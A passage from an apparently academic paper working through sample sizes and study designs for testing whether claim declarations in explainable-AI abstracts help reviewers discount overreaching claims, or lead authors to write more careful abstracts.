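Detecting a one-point difference requires about 131 reviewers per group, assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 as Yavchitz and colleagues did. With three groups for each of the two types of claim, the study would need about 790 reviewers. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many. If each reviewer judged several abstracts, the study would need fewer people, but reviewers might guess its purpose after seeing two or three declarations. Comparing how much the declaration changes ratings of overreaching and supported claims would also take a larger sample than measuring either change alone.

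| Ratings of overreaching claims | Ratings of supported claims | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | Declarations help reviewers recognise overreach |
| Fall | Fall by as much | Declarations make reviewers more sceptical in general |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Reviewers do not act on declarations |
| Rise | Rise or stay the same | Reviewers treat declarations as a mark of quality |

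This experiment would test whether reviewers notice a mismatch and discount the claim when the label is correct. It would not test whether authors choose correct labels or write more careful abstracts. To study that, a conference could require a randomly chosen half of its authors to include a declaration when they submit. Assessors who could not see the declarations would then count the abstracts that overreach in each group.

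Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomised 24 manuscripts in this way at the medical journal BMJ Open, so the design is feasible, but that sample is small. If declarations cut the share of XAI abstracts that overreach from 50% to 25%, a conference would need about 55 papers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the share fell only to 40%, it would need about 385 per group. A workshop pilot like the one Gipiškis and Kurasova propose could therefore reveal a large improvement, but reliably detecting a modest one would require a large conference.
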